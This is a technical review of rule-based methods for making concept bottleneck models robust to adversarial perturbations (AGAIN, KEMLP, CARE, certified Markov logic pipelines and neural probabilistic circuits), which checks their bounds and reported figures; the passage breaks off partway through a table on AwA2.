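AGAIN repairs a flagged explanation by flipping concepts, which means switching them from on to off or the reverse. It leaves the label alone, on the assumption that the perturbation has not affected it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take each broken rule in turn and try every way of flipping its concepts. A rule about two concepts allows three trials (the first, the second or both), and a rule about a concept and a label allows one.
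2. Score each trial by the change in satisfied weight, s = Σⱼ wⱼ(ψⱼ after − ψⱼ before), counting the rule itself and the neighbouring rules that share its concepts.
3. Keep the best trial for each broken rule, then carry out all of these flips together.
4. Pass the repaired concepts to the task predictor, which computes the final label. Concepts that AGAIN didn't flip keep their original values, such as 0.7.

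For the first step, the paper's main text applies the procedure to the rules that hold, but its pseudocode applies it to the broken ones. The pseudocode must be right, because flipping one concept in a satisfied coexistence or exclusion rule always breaks that rule.

In the example only the exclusion rule is broken, so there are three trials.

| Flip | Exclusion rule | Bird rule | Total s |
|---|---|---|---|
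| Feathers off | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Fur off | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Both off | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

AGAIN switches off fur, which leaves "feathers, no fur, bird". This outcome depends on the label, since the first two trials would tie without the bird rule. Suppose the photograph instead shows a cat, with fur at 0.99 and feathers at 0.51, and the model wrongly labels it "bird". AGAIN still switches off fur. The semantic probabilistic layer described earlier would do better here. Given the exclusion rule alone, it would use the two probabilities to assign 99% probability to "fur, no feathers".

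Making all the flips at once can also leave rules broken. Suppose three rules have equal weights: "beak if and only if feathers", "whiskers if and only if fur", and "feathers or fur, not both". The network predicts a beak and whiskers but neither feathers nor fur, which breaks all three. The best flip for the beak rule is to add feathers, and the best flip for the whiskers rule is to add fur, because each flip on its own also fixes the third rule. Making both flips gives the animal feathers and fur, which breaks the third rule again. Adding feathers and removing the whiskers would have satisfied all three rules.

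A single pass keeps the computation small. Li and colleagues calculate that M concepts require at most 12M(M − 1) trials, which is about 149,000 for 112 concepts. In tests on CUB with graphs of 30, 60, 90 and 112 concepts, the running time grew in proportion to the size of the graph, and checking and repair added only milliseconds.

### Where the rules and weights come from

The class–concept rules on CUB come from scores for how strongly each attribute goes with each species. Scores around 50 yield no rule, which leaves rules for 11,300 of the 22,400 possible species–concept pairs.

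Li and colleagues derive the concept–concept rules by computing the correlation between each pair of concepts' scores across the 200 species. A correlation above 0.8 becomes a coexistence rule, and one below −0.5 becomes an exclusion rule. They report 3,763 such rules, but there are only 6,216 pairs of concepts, so 61% of the pairs would have to be this strongly correlated. That is surprising for attributes as varied as wing colour and beak shape.

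A negative correlation between two concepts is also weak grounds for an exclusion rule, which requires exactly one of them to be present. Suppose 35% of species show only the first concept, 35% show only the second, and 30% show neither. The correlation is −0.54, which is low enough to create the rule, but the 30% of species that show neither concept break it.

The class–concept rules have a more serious problem if applied as written. AGAIN sets every label except the predicted one to 0 but keeps the rules about those other labels in the graph. The rule "Goldfinch or black wings, not both" requires exactly one of the two to be true, so it requires black wings on every bird that the model does not label a goldfinch.

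Suppose that crows and ravens have black wings, that goldfinches and four other species do not, and that all seven rules have equal weight. The model labels a photograph "goldfinch". Switching the black-wings concept on satisfies the exclusion rules of the four other species. Switching it off satisfies the goldfinch's own rule and the coexistence rules for crows and ravens, because those two labels and the concept are then all absent. The graph therefore gives a higher score to a goldfinch with black wings, by four rules to three. The published results are too good for this to have happened often. The software probably counts only the rules about the predicted species, although the paper describes no such step.

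The weights on CUB are the experts' confidence scores, converted directly to numbers between 0 and 1, which are low by the standards of Markov logic. Even the maximum weight of 1 makes an assignment that satisfies a rule only 2.7 times as probable as one that breaks it. If "bird if and only if feathers" were the only rule and had this weight, a bird would have feathers with a probability of just 73%. Raising that to 95% would require a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9.

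On the other two datasets, Li and colleagues learn the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the concepts in the training examples most probable given their labels. Domingos and Lowd explain that the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the number of times its rule holds in the data minus the number expected under the model. Learning therefore raises a weight as long as its rule holds more often in the data than the model predicts.

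Li and colleagues assume that unperturbed training examples satisfy every rule. If this were true, the model's expected number of satisfied rules would always be too low, and the weights would grow without limit. Capping the weights at 1 would then make them all equal, so learning would not separate strong rules from weak ones.

Their own example shows that the assumption is false. In Synthetic-MNIST, where each image combines four digits, class 0 contains the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6. The example has six exclusion rules: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 4 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 5. A completely correct explanation for class 0 breaks three of them, because 4 and 6 are both present, 7 and 8 are both absent, and 9 and 5 are both absent. Learned weights can limit the damage, since a rule that training examples often break will get a lower weight.

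Li and colleagues removed some of Synthetic-MNIST's rules at random to imitate incomplete knowledge, leaving 46. MIMIC-III EWS, the medical dataset, has 179 rules. Its 144 class–concept rules come from a probability analysis by Havasi and colleagues, and its 35 concept–concept rules come from a measure of similarity between concepts.

### Results on perturbed inputs

Li and colleagues tested AGAIN on inputs with small perturbations of four strengths, which change the predicted concepts but not the predicted label. The perturbations remove relevant concepts from the explanation and add irrelevant ones.

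The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers retrain a model on perturbed inputs paired with the correct explanations. They must know the kind of perturbation in advance, so the experiments distinguish known perturbations, which were used in retraining, from unknown ones. AGAIN needs no retraining, so the distinction doesn't apply to it.

The paper uses five measures:

- LSM, the logical satisfaction metric, scores how well explanations satisfy the weighted rules in the graph.
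- E-ACC, explanatory accuracy, is the share of concepts that match the annotations.
- P-ACC, predictive accuracy, is the share of correct labels after the repaired concepts have gone through the task predictor.
- IR, the identification rate, is the share of perturbed inputs that the threshold test flags.
- SR, the success rate, is the share of unperturbed inputs that pass the test.

Under unknown perturbations, the test flagged 97.2% to 98.3% of the perturbed photographs on CUB and 98.3% to 100% of the perturbed records in the medical data. Of the unperturbed inputs, 98.7% passed on CUB and all passed in the medical data.

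The CUB figure is hard to reconcile with the strict threshold. AGAIN's concept accuracy on clean photographs is 97.5%, which means about three wrong concepts per bird, and the rules on CUB come from high-confidence scores. One broken rule should usually be enough to flag an explanation. Wrong concepts can still pass if they fit a wrongly predicted species, which may explain part of the difference.

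The next table compares AGAIN with other methods on CUB. The last three columns are for the strongest unknown perturbation.

| Method | LSM, clean | LSM | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | 96.3 | 39.4 | – | – |
| CBM with adversarial training | 93.4 | 39.7 | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Best of eight adversarially trained models on each measure | 94.4 | 66.7 | 81.5% | 59.8% |
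| CBM with C-HMCNN's rule layer | 96.5 | 85.0 | 84.5% | 59.4% |
| Plain rule set without a factor graph | – | 86.1 | – | – |
| AGAIN | 96.3 | 92.1 | 93.9% | 59.6% |

Adversarial training raised the CBM's LSM from 39.4 to 59.6 under the strongest known perturbation but made almost no difference under the unknown one. AGAIN's LSM stayed above 91 under both. On average, AGAIN got about 7 of 112 concepts wrong, compared with 22 for the adversarially trained CBM. Label accuracy was about the same for every method, and Li and colleagues state that the factor graph does not improve it.

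AGAIN also scored highest on the medical data. Under the strongest unknown perturbation, its LSM was 92.3, compared with 83.5 for C-HMCNN and 30.7 for the CBM. Its concept accuracy under that perturbation was 93.2%, compared with 76.8% for the adversarially trained CBM. The differences were smaller on Synthetic-MNIST, where concept accuracy was 96.8% for AGAIN and 89.4% for the adversarially trained CBM.

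Most of the improvement in LSM comes from having rules at all. The plain rule set accounts for 47 of the 53 points between the CBM and AGAIN on CUB, and the factor graph with its weights adds the other six. A second experiment removed one type of rule at a time, again under unknown perturbations:

| Rules in the graph | Weakest perturbation | Strongest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 39.4 |
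| Concept–concept only | 91.4 | 80.1 |
| Class–concept only | 92.5 | 84.0 |
| Both | 94.5 | 92.1 |

Class–concept rules helped more, perhaps because there are three times as many of them. C-HMCNN received only the concept–concept rules, and when AGAIN was limited to the same type, it scored lower than C-HMCNN at all four strengths, for instance 80.1 against 85.0 at the strongest. AGAIN's lead over C-HMCNN therefore depends on the class–concept rules. DeepProbLog, which constrains only the label, scored the same as the plain CBM.

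Some of the published numbers are wrong. For C-HMCNN, the paper prints the same four values and standard deviations for concept accuracy on CUB under unknown perturbations as for LSM on the medical data. One set must be a copying mistake. The 84.5% in the comparison above is the figure for known perturbations, and the figure for unknown perturbations should be the same because C-HMCNN involves no retraining. The text also reports an average LSM gain of 41.83% over adversarially trained models on Synthetic-MNIST, but the values in the corresponding table imply about 14%.

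### What the rule score rewards

AGAIN flips concepts to increase the total weight of the rules they satisfy, and LSM measures how well explanations satisfy the same rules with the same weights. A high LSM therefore shows that the repair works as an optimiser, but not that the rules are right or that the repaired concepts are in the picture. Li and colleagues treat LSM as a measure of how comprehensible an explanation is, but no person judged the explanations. Concept accuracy is better evidence because it is measured against annotations that do not depend on the graph.

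LSM can exceed 1, which Li and colleagues give as its maximum. The formula divides exp(Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ) by the product of wᵢe over all the rules, so a satisfied rule with weight w contributes a factor of e^w / (we). This factor equals 1 only if w is 1, and is greater than 1 for any smaller weight. In the animal example, the repaired explanation scores 6.05 / 5.99 = 1.01. With 15,063 satisfied rules of weight 0.9, the score would be about 10³⁵.

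The published scores must come from some other calculation, but it is unclear which. The paper describes LSM as based on a weighted sum of satisfied rules, which suggests a percentage. That is hard to reconcile with the adversarially trained CBM, which has an LSM of 39.7 even though 80.4% of its concepts are correct. If a fifth of the concepts are wrong and they appear in a typical number of rules, they can break only about a quarter of all the rules. LSM is therefore more useful for ranking the methods than as an absolute measure.

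### Repair depends on the label

The repair assumes that a perturbation leaves the predicted label unchanged, and the experiments use only perturbations that do. But an unchanged label can still be wrong. AGAIN's label accuracy on clean CUB photographs is 62.5%, so the repair would start from the wrong species in more than a third of cases. Koh and colleagues reached 76% to 80% with the same kind of concept predictor and a linear task predictor. On the medical data, AGAIN's label accuracy is only about 50%. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a wrong label leads to a wrong repair.

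A correct label causes a different problem on CUB, where every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A table listing the attributes of each of the 200 species could replace the whole repair. It would return the list for the predicted species without using the predicted concepts, so no perturbation that preserves the label could affect the result.

Li and colleagues did not test such a table, but we can estimate its accuracy. Under the strongest unknown perturbation, the label is right for 59.6% of the photographs, and the table would get every concept right for these. It would match AGAIN's overall accuracy of 93.9% if it got 85% of the concepts right for the other photographs. This seems plausible, since a network tends to confuse species that look alike and so share most of their attributes.

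On Synthetic-MNIST the class also determines the concepts, and label accuracy is about 98%, so the table would reach a concept accuracy of at least 98%. AGAIN reaches 96.8% under the strongest unknown perturbation. High concept accuracy after repair on these two datasets is therefore not evidence that AGAIN recovered anything from the image.

The medical data provide a better test because the label doesn't determine the concepts. Different combinations of abnormal vital signs can add up to the same early warning score. AGAIN's 93.2% concept accuracy on these data is therefore harder to explain as a look-up from the label. A fair comparison would still need a baseline that gives each concept its most common value for the predicted score.

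The other limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge is that developers have to rebuild the factor graph if new knowledge in a field changes the rules. They don't have to retrain the network, but they need new association scores or new annotated examples to set the weights.

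## What guarantees does a factor graph over a network's predictions give?

Li and colleagues give a proof that AGAIN's concepts become more accurate as the factor graph gains rules. They adapt it from earlier work that used rules to protect a class label rather than an explanation. In that work, several classifiers process the same input and a factor graph combines their predictions, so fooling one classifier may not change the result.

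### A true rule can spread an error

Rules may not help against such attacks. Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, gives a small counterexample. Two images show the handwritten digits 1 and 4, and the rule is that the digits add up to 5. For the first image, the network gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 2 the remaining 0.1. For the second, it gives each digit from 1 to 4 a probability of about 0.25, with 4 slightly ahead. With the rule, the model correctly outputs "1 and 4" with a probability of about 0.9.

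An attacker then alters the first image so that the network's probabilities for 1 and 2 swap. Without the rule, the model predicts "2 and 4" and gets one digit wrong. With the rule, it cannot output that pair, so it predicts "2 and 3" with a probability of about 0.9 and gets both digits wrong.

The outcome depends on the network's confidence about the second image. After the attack, "1 and 4" scores 0.1 times the probability of a 4, and "2 and 3" scores 0.9 times the probability of a 3. The correct pair wins if the network assigns a 4 more than nine times the probability of a 3. A rule passes evidence from one prediction to another, so it corrects an attacked prediction only when the evidence from the other predictions is stronger than that of the attacked one. Teso adds that knowing the rules might help an attacker decide which prediction to attack.

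### KEMLP

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, obtain the extra evidence from additional classifiers. Their system, KEMLP, starts with a main model that needs protection, such as a network that recognises stop signs. It adds auxiliary models for related questions, such as whether the sign is an octagon. Each model outputs yes or no, and the final answer o is a separate variable. Three types of factor connect the models to o:

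- The main model's factor equals 1 if o agrees with the main model's output.
- A permissive model detects something sufficient for the label. Its factor equals 1 if the rule "if the model's output is yes, then o is yes" holds.
- A preventative model detects something necessary for the label. Its factor equals 1 if the rule "if o is yes, then the model's output is yes" holds.

The probability of each answer is

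P(o | outputs) ∝ exp(b_o + w\*f\* + Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ)

Here f\* is the main model's factor, fᵢ and fⱼ are the permissive and preventative factors, the w's are their weights, and b_o is a starting score for each answer. KEMLP predicts the more probable answer, which takes very little computation because o has only two values.

The formula amounts to a weighted vote. A permissive model counts only when it outputs "yes", in favour of the label. When it outputs "no", its rule holds for both values of o, so it adds the same weight to both. A preventative model counts only when it outputs "no", against the label. Suppose an attack makes the main model, which has a weight of 1.5, miss a stop sign. Two permissive detectors, one for octagons and one for the word "STOP", each have a weight of 1 and output "yes". If the starting scores are equal, "yes" wins by 2 to 1.5. KEMLP learns the weights by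 maximum likelihood, which gives more influence to models that stay accurate under attack.

In one experiment, attackers physically altered stop signs. The main model's accuracy was 100% on normal signs and 5% on altered ones. KEMLP raised accuracy on the altered signs to 87.5% and kept it at 100% on normal ones. The accuracies in this test are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only about 40 signs. A network trained specifically against physical attacks reached 90% on the altered signs without any rules, and 100% when used as KEMLP's main model.

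In some tests, attackers had full access to the main model only. In others, they attacked a copy that imitated the whole pipeline. They never had direct access to the auxiliary models, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker also targets the octagon detector.

### Certified robustness with Markov logic

KEMLP's experiments cover only the attacks that its developers tried, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) derive a two-part certificate for a set of networks whose outputs feed into a Markov logic network.

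The first part limits how far each network's output can move. Yang and colleagues smooth the network by averaging its output over many copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length r can move a smoothed probability p only within the range

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and r = σ, the range is 0.61 to 0.99.

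The second part bounds how far the final answer's probability can move when all these probabilities vary within their ranges. The answer's probability is Z₁/Z₂, where Z₁ is the total score of the assignments in which the answer is true and Z₂ is the total score of all assignments. Dividing the largest possible Z₁ by the smallest possible Z₂ gives an upper bound. This bound always holds, but it can be loose because the two extremes may require different perturbations, so the method adds adjustable terms to tighten it. If the lower bound on the probability of a correct "yes" stays above 0.5, no perturbation of that size can change the answer.

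The certificate requires exact values of Z₁ and Z₂, so it has the same computational problem as Markov logic. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing the answer's probability, so their certificate is practical only for small graphs or graphs whose structure simplifies the computation.

One experiment used 25 networks to classify photographs of 18 primate species, with one network for each species and one for each of seven wider groups. The rules included that every gorilla is a great ape and that nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. The next table gives the share of predictions that the certificate proved correct, with σ and r both 0.25.

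| Networks under attack | With rules | Single network, no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |

The comparison probably favours the rules unfairly. The figure for the single network hardly changes with the share of networks under attack, so it seems to assume that this network is always attacked, while up to 90% of the networks in the other column are not. In a concept bottleneck model, altering one photograph changes the input used to predict every concept. A second experiment, on stock-market news, did attack all the networks, by lowering each one's confidence in its first choice by 0.5. The certificate then covered 100% of predictions with rules and 94.7% without.

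A certificate guarantees that an answer will not change, but the answer can still be wrong. In the first row of the table, the method with rules certified 95.0% of predictions as stable, including 10.0% that were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the method's 96.1% accuracy on unperturbed photographs. A wrong prediction that is certified as stable must also be wrong without a perturbation, so at most 3.9% of predictions should be both certified and wrong.

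### CARE

CARE removes the need for exact inference and so can use far more rules than the earlier certificate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, replace the Markov logic network's distribution with a simpler one that treats all the statements as independent. This is a variational approximation, meaning that training makes the simple distribution as close as possible to the intended one. A graph convolutional network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, computes the probability of each statement. Its edges connect statements that share a rule, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. Training alternates between two steps:

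1. Keep the rule weights fixed and adjust the graph network, both to match the Markov logic distribution and to predict the true labels.
2. Keep the graph network fixed and adjust the rule weights.

CARE's certificate comes from smoothing the whole pipeline. The pipeline classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image, and the share of copies that yield the most common class determines how large a perturbation the result can withstand. When the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, certifying a perturbation of length 2 requires about 98% of the copies to agree. Smoothing works for any classifier, so the guarantee does not depend on how good the approximation is. For the same reason, the certificate covers only the predicted class and does not guarantee that the final statements satisfy the rules.

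The largest experiment used a dataset of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, such as "furry", and 1,590 rules. For perturbations of length 2, CARE certified the correct class for 61.8% of images, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method. A single network trained on the same attributes without rules reached 34.0%, so the attribute labels alone do not explain the gain. Most of the gain was present even without perturbation, when CARE scored 87.0% and the best alternative 62.2% at the same noise level. The rules and extra networks seem mainly to recover accuracy lost to the noise.

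CARE is a direct successor to both earlier systems. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on KEMLP's road signs, where the gain was small, from 83.3% to 84.4% for perturbations of length 0.4.

### The accuracy bound behind AGAIN

Gürel and colleagues describe each auxiliary model by two rates. The truth rate α is how often it votes for the right answer when it should, and the false rate ε is how often it votes for the wrong one. They consider n permissive and n preventative models with the same rates, and a main model that is right on all clean inputs and wrong on all attacked ones. Their bound is

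accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

Li and colleagues adapt this to concepts. N is the number of factors connected to a concept, T is the rate at which a factor holds when the concept has its right value, and F is the rate when it has the wrong value. They state that each concept is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2N(T − F))

The paper cites KEMLP for this step, but the difference is no longer squared. The paper's preceding theorem still squares the corresponding term, so the omission looks like a mistake. Squaring a positive number below 1 makes it smaller, so the version without the square states a stronger guarantee.

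A simple case shows that this guarantee is false. Let N = 10, T = 0.55 and F = 0.45, with equal weights. The bound without the square is then 0.86. In the proof, a concept is right if the rules that hold have more than half the total weight, which here means at least six of the ten rules. If the rules are independent and each holds 55% of the time, the probability that at least six hold is only 0.50. The bound with the square is 0.18, which is correct but too low to be of much use.

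Even the squared version overstates the guarantee when N is large. Both proofs rely on a form of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms falls far below its expected value. A coexistence or exclusion rule holds for exactly one of a concept's two values, so each rule counts as a vote for either the right value or the wrong one. For such votes, the inequality gives an exponent of N(T − F)²/2, a quarter of the squared version. KEMLP's exponent also appears to be twice what the inequality supports, because the sum includes votes from 2n models.

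AGAIN's proof defines accuracy as the product over all concepts, which is the probability that the whole explanation is right if errors on different concepts are independent. The table applies the three exponents to CUB's 112 concepts, with T − F = 0.1. Each concept has 168 rules on average, counting each concept–concept rule once for each of its two concepts.

| Exponent | One concept, N = 10 | All 112, N = 10 | One concept, N = 168 | All 112, N = 168 |
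|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2N(T − F), as in AGAIN | 0.86 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2N(T − F)², as in KEMLP | 0.18 | 10⁻⁸³ | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| N(T − F)²/2 | 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | 0.57 | 10⁻²⁷ |

With ten rules per concept, no version guarantees anything useful about a whole explanation, and with 168 rules only the incorrect version does. If the rules were more reliable, with T − F at 0.5, even the weakest exponent would imply that all 112 concepts are almost certainly right, provided that the rules' errors are independent.

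### Why thousands of rules may count as a few

Independence is essential because an additional vote helps only if it adds new evidence. If every pair of N votes has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 168 rules are only as reliable as about 9.5 independent ones, and adding more rules could not raise this above 10.

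The rules on CUB are far from independent. About 101 of the 168 are class–concept rules, which all depend on the same predicted label. For a given predicted species, their combined effect on black wings is the same for every photograph, so they act as a single piece of evidence. If the predicted species is wrong, that evidence can be wrong too. The other 67 rules connect the concept to other concepts, which the same network predicts from the same photograph, so an attack that changes many concepts at once affects many of these rules together.

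Independence is more plausible for KEMLP and CARE, which use separate models for different questions. Zhang and colleagues attacked 12 of their networks one at a time and found that each attack affected only a few of the others. This result does not rule out an attack designed to fool many networks together, and it is little evidence of independence between concepts that share a network.

The bound also requires T to be greater than F during the attack. Li and colleagues argue that this holds when the rules are correct and the neighbouring concepts have their true values, but the attack changes those values. If it corrupts so many neighbours that a typical rule favours the wrong value, T falls below F. Additional independent rules then make the wrong value more certain, as in Teso's example, where a correct rule spread the error.

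The proof also does not show that the graph improves on the original network. The lower bound on accuracy is zero when there are no rules, and from this Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy is always higher with the graph than without it. But accuracy can be well above its lower bound, and the concept predictor alone can be highly accurate on clean photographs.

The case for adding rules therefore depends on experiments. When Li and colleagues varied the size of the graph, concept accuracy under attack rose with the number of factors and began to level off around the size they had chosen. Redundant rules would explain the leveling off, but accuracy also has less room to improve as it approaches 100%.

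## How does a probabilistic circuit compute a class from recognised attributes?

Exact probabilities in a factor graph require the sum Z, which is usually too hard to compute when there are many concepts. A probabilistic circuit represents a joint distribution in a form that makes such sums efficient to compute. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one as the task predictor of a concept bottleneck model. In this model, called a neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), a neural network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and the circuit computes the probability of each class given those attributes.

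### Sums, products and leaves

A probabilistic circuit is a graph with three kinds of node:

- A leaf node outputs 1 if a variable has a particular value and 0 if it doesn't.
- A product node multiplies its inputs.
- A sum node multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results.

The final node outputs the probability of the whole assignment. Chen and colleagues give a small example with two attributes, A₁ and A₂, and a class Y, each either 0 or 1. The circuit has one product node for each of three rules and a sum node that adds their outputs. The paper does not specify the weights, so suppose they are as follows.

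| A₁ | A₂ | Y | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

For the assignment A₁ = 1, A₂ = 1, Y = 1, only the second product is 1, so the circuit outputs 0.3. A variable is open when all its leaves are set to 1. With both attributes open and Y = 1, the circuit outputs 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the probability of class 1. A conditional probability is one output divided by another, so it takes two passes through the circuit. For instance, the probability that A₁ = 1 given class 1 is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

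Setting all of a variable's leaves to 1 is a shortcut for adding up the circuit's outputs for each value of that variable. The shortcut is guaranteed to work if the circuit has two properties:

- Decomposability means that the inputs of a product node have no variables in common. The product of "A₁ = 1" and "A₁ = 0" breaks this condition. It is 0 for either value of A₁, so the true total is 0, but the shortcut gives 1.
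- Smoothness means that the inputs of a sum node all cover the same variables. A sum node that adds "A₁ = 1" and "A₂ = 1", each with a weight of 0.5, breaks this condition. Its outputs for the four assignments add up to 2, but the shortcut gives 1.

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) calls decomposability the key property and smoothness mostly cosmetic, since developers can usually make a circuit smooth by adding the missing variables. The three-rule circuit has both properties because each product covers A₁, A₂ and Y exactly once.

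The compiled circuits behind the semantic loss have a third property, determinism: for any complete assignment, at most one input of each sum node is above zero. According to *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024), a probabilistic circuit needs determinism to find the most probable assignment efficiently, but not to compute marginal or conditional probabilities.

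### From attributes to a class

An attribute is a group of related concepts. Colour is an attribute, for example, and "red", "blue" and "white" are its values. For each attribute, the network outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so it cannot give both "red" and "blue" a probability of 0.9.

Chen and colleagues tested this change alone by replacing the concept predictor of an ordinary CBM with an attribute network and keeping the linear task predictor. Concept accuracy rose from 82.2% to 89.7% on photographs of animals and from 32.5% to 45.0% on faces. (Both figures for faces are below what guessing yes or no would give, so the measure probably requires several concepts to be right at once.) But the average distance between predicted and annotated probabilities grew from 0.051 to 0.078 on the animals, so the evidence for attributes is mixed.

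NPC relies on two assumptions. The first, sufficient attributes, is that the input contains no further information about the class once the attributes are known. For a traffic sign, "red", "circle" and "slash" are enough to identify "no entry". The second, complete information, is that the attributes are independent of each other given the input. The probability of class y is then

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a) · Πₖ P(aₖ | x)

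The sum runs over every combination a of attribute values. The circuit supplies P(y | a), and the network supplies the probability of each value aₖ. On MNIST addition, P(y | a) is 1 if the digits add up to y and 0 otherwise, so the formula is the same as DeepProbLog's. Unlike DeepProbLog's network, NPC's learns from digit labels.

The circuit models which attribute values occur together, but the prediction formula uses only the circuit's class probabilities for each combination of values. An implausible combination therefore keeps whatever probability the network gives it.

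The formula also limits the number of attributes. Each query to the circuit is fast, but the sum needs queries for every combination of attribute values. The animal dataset has four attributes with 9, 6, 9 and 7 values, which makes 3,402 combinations. CUB has 112 yes-or-no concepts, which would make far too many combinations to sum over.

Training has three stages:

1. Attribute recognition. The network learns to predict the annotated values. The loss for each attribute is divided by the logarithm of its number of values, so that attributes with many values don't dominate.
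2. Circuit construction. Developers either learn the circuit from data or write it from rules.
3. Joint optimisation. Both parts train together to raise the probability of the correct class. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the circuit fixed at this stage and changed only the network, which they found faster and more accurate.

### Learned circuits and circuits written from rules

To learn a circuit's structure, Chen and colleagues use LearnSPN, an algorithm that Gens and Domingos introduced in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks*. It first tries to split the variables into roughly independent groups. If this works, it creates a product node and repeats the process on each group. Otherwise, it clusters similar training examples, creates a sum node and repeats the process on each cluster. A second algorithm, CCCP, then adjusts the weights, raising the likelihood of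 the training data with each step.

A learned circuit can generalise to unseen combinations of attributes. If colour and limb type are roughly independent within a cluster of similar animals, LearnSPN multiplies a distribution over colours by a distribution over limb types. If the cluster contains grey animals and animals with hooves, the circuit gives "grey with hooves" a positive probability even when no training animal had both.

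A circuit written from rules has one product node per rule and a single sum node, as in the three-rule example. Each rule specifies a value for every attribute and for the class. Chen and colleagues call these rules "human-predefined", but in their experiments they generated them by counting training examples. Every example yields a rule, and a rule's weight is its frequency, the share of examples that yield it, so the circuit is a frequency table of the training data.

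Such a table has gaps. Suppose in the three-rule example the network gives A₁ = 1 a probability of 0.8 and A₂ = 1 a probability of 0.7.

| A₁ | A₂ | Probability from the network | Class according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | no rule |

Class 1 gets 0.70 and class 0 gets 0.06. The rule weights make no difference here, because no two rules have the same attribute values but different classes.

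The remaining 0.24 falls on a combination that no rule covers. The circuit gives this combination a probability of zero, so P(y | a) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Software could drop the 0.24 and rescale the rest, which would give class 1 a probability of 0.92. It could also divide the 0.24 equally between the classes, which would give class 1 0.82. The predicted class is the same either way, and it would still depend only on the covered combinations if they held just 2% of the probability.

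### The error bound

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on NPC's error, measured as total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If both assumptions hold, then

error of NPC ≤ error of the attribute network + 2 × error of the circuit

The proof replaces the model's estimated probabilities with their true values, one part of the model at a time. Replacing the network's attribute probabilities changes the class probabilities by at most the network's error. Replacing the circuit's P(y | a) adds at most twice the circuit's error, because P(y | a) is the joint probability divided by the attribute probability, and both can be wrong.

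The network's error is in turn at most the sum of its errors on the individual attributes. With four attributes at 0.02 each and a circuit error of 0.05, the bound is 4 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.18. The bound is much weaker on difficult data. The attribute network in the comparison with the CBM had an average error of 0.176 on faces. For five attributes, that gives 0.88 before counting the circuit's error, which is already close to the maximum possible distance of 1.

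### Accuracy on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested NPC on MNIST addition and three other datasets. GTSRB contains 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs, with colour, shape, symbol and text as attributes. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which the researchers sorted into 127 classes based on eight concepts such as "smiling". AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table includes two other concept-based models. CEM represents each concept as a list of numbers that have no individual meaning, and Deep Concept Reasoner builds a separate rule for each input.

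| Model | MNIST addition | GTSRB | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 99.1% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 93.4% |
| CBM | 98.6% | 99.8% | 16.6% | 82.3% |
| CEM | 98.7% | 99.7% | 25.2% | 85.1% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 94.6% | 87.1% | 7.1% | 44.1% |
| NPC, learned circuit | 99.2% | 99.9% | 33.7% | 87.3% |
| NPC, rule-written circuit | 99.2% | 99.9% | 31.7% | 68.5% |

Most of the models score close to 100% on the first two datasets, so CelebA and AwA2 are more informative. The learned circuit outperforms every other concept-based model on both, but it trails the black-box network by three points on CelebA and six on AwA2.

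The assumption of sufficient attributes fails on both datasets. A zebra is black and white, but the circuit accepts only one colour at a time, so the training procedure picks one of the annotated values at random for each attribute. The photograph then contains information about the class that the chosen values lack. On CelebA, the five attributes have 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values, which gives 108 combinations, too few for each of the 127 classes to have its own.

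The circuit can also predict a class when an attribute is missing, by setting all of that attribute's leaves to 1. On the traffic signs, leaving out colour or shape made little difference to accuracy, but leaving out the symbol or text reduced it considerably. Only the text distinguishes one speed limit from another.

### What the gap on AwA2 says about rules

The rule-written circuit is 19 points behind the learned one on AwA2. The gap was even larger before joint optimisation.

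| AwA2 | Before joint optimisation | After |
|---|---|---|
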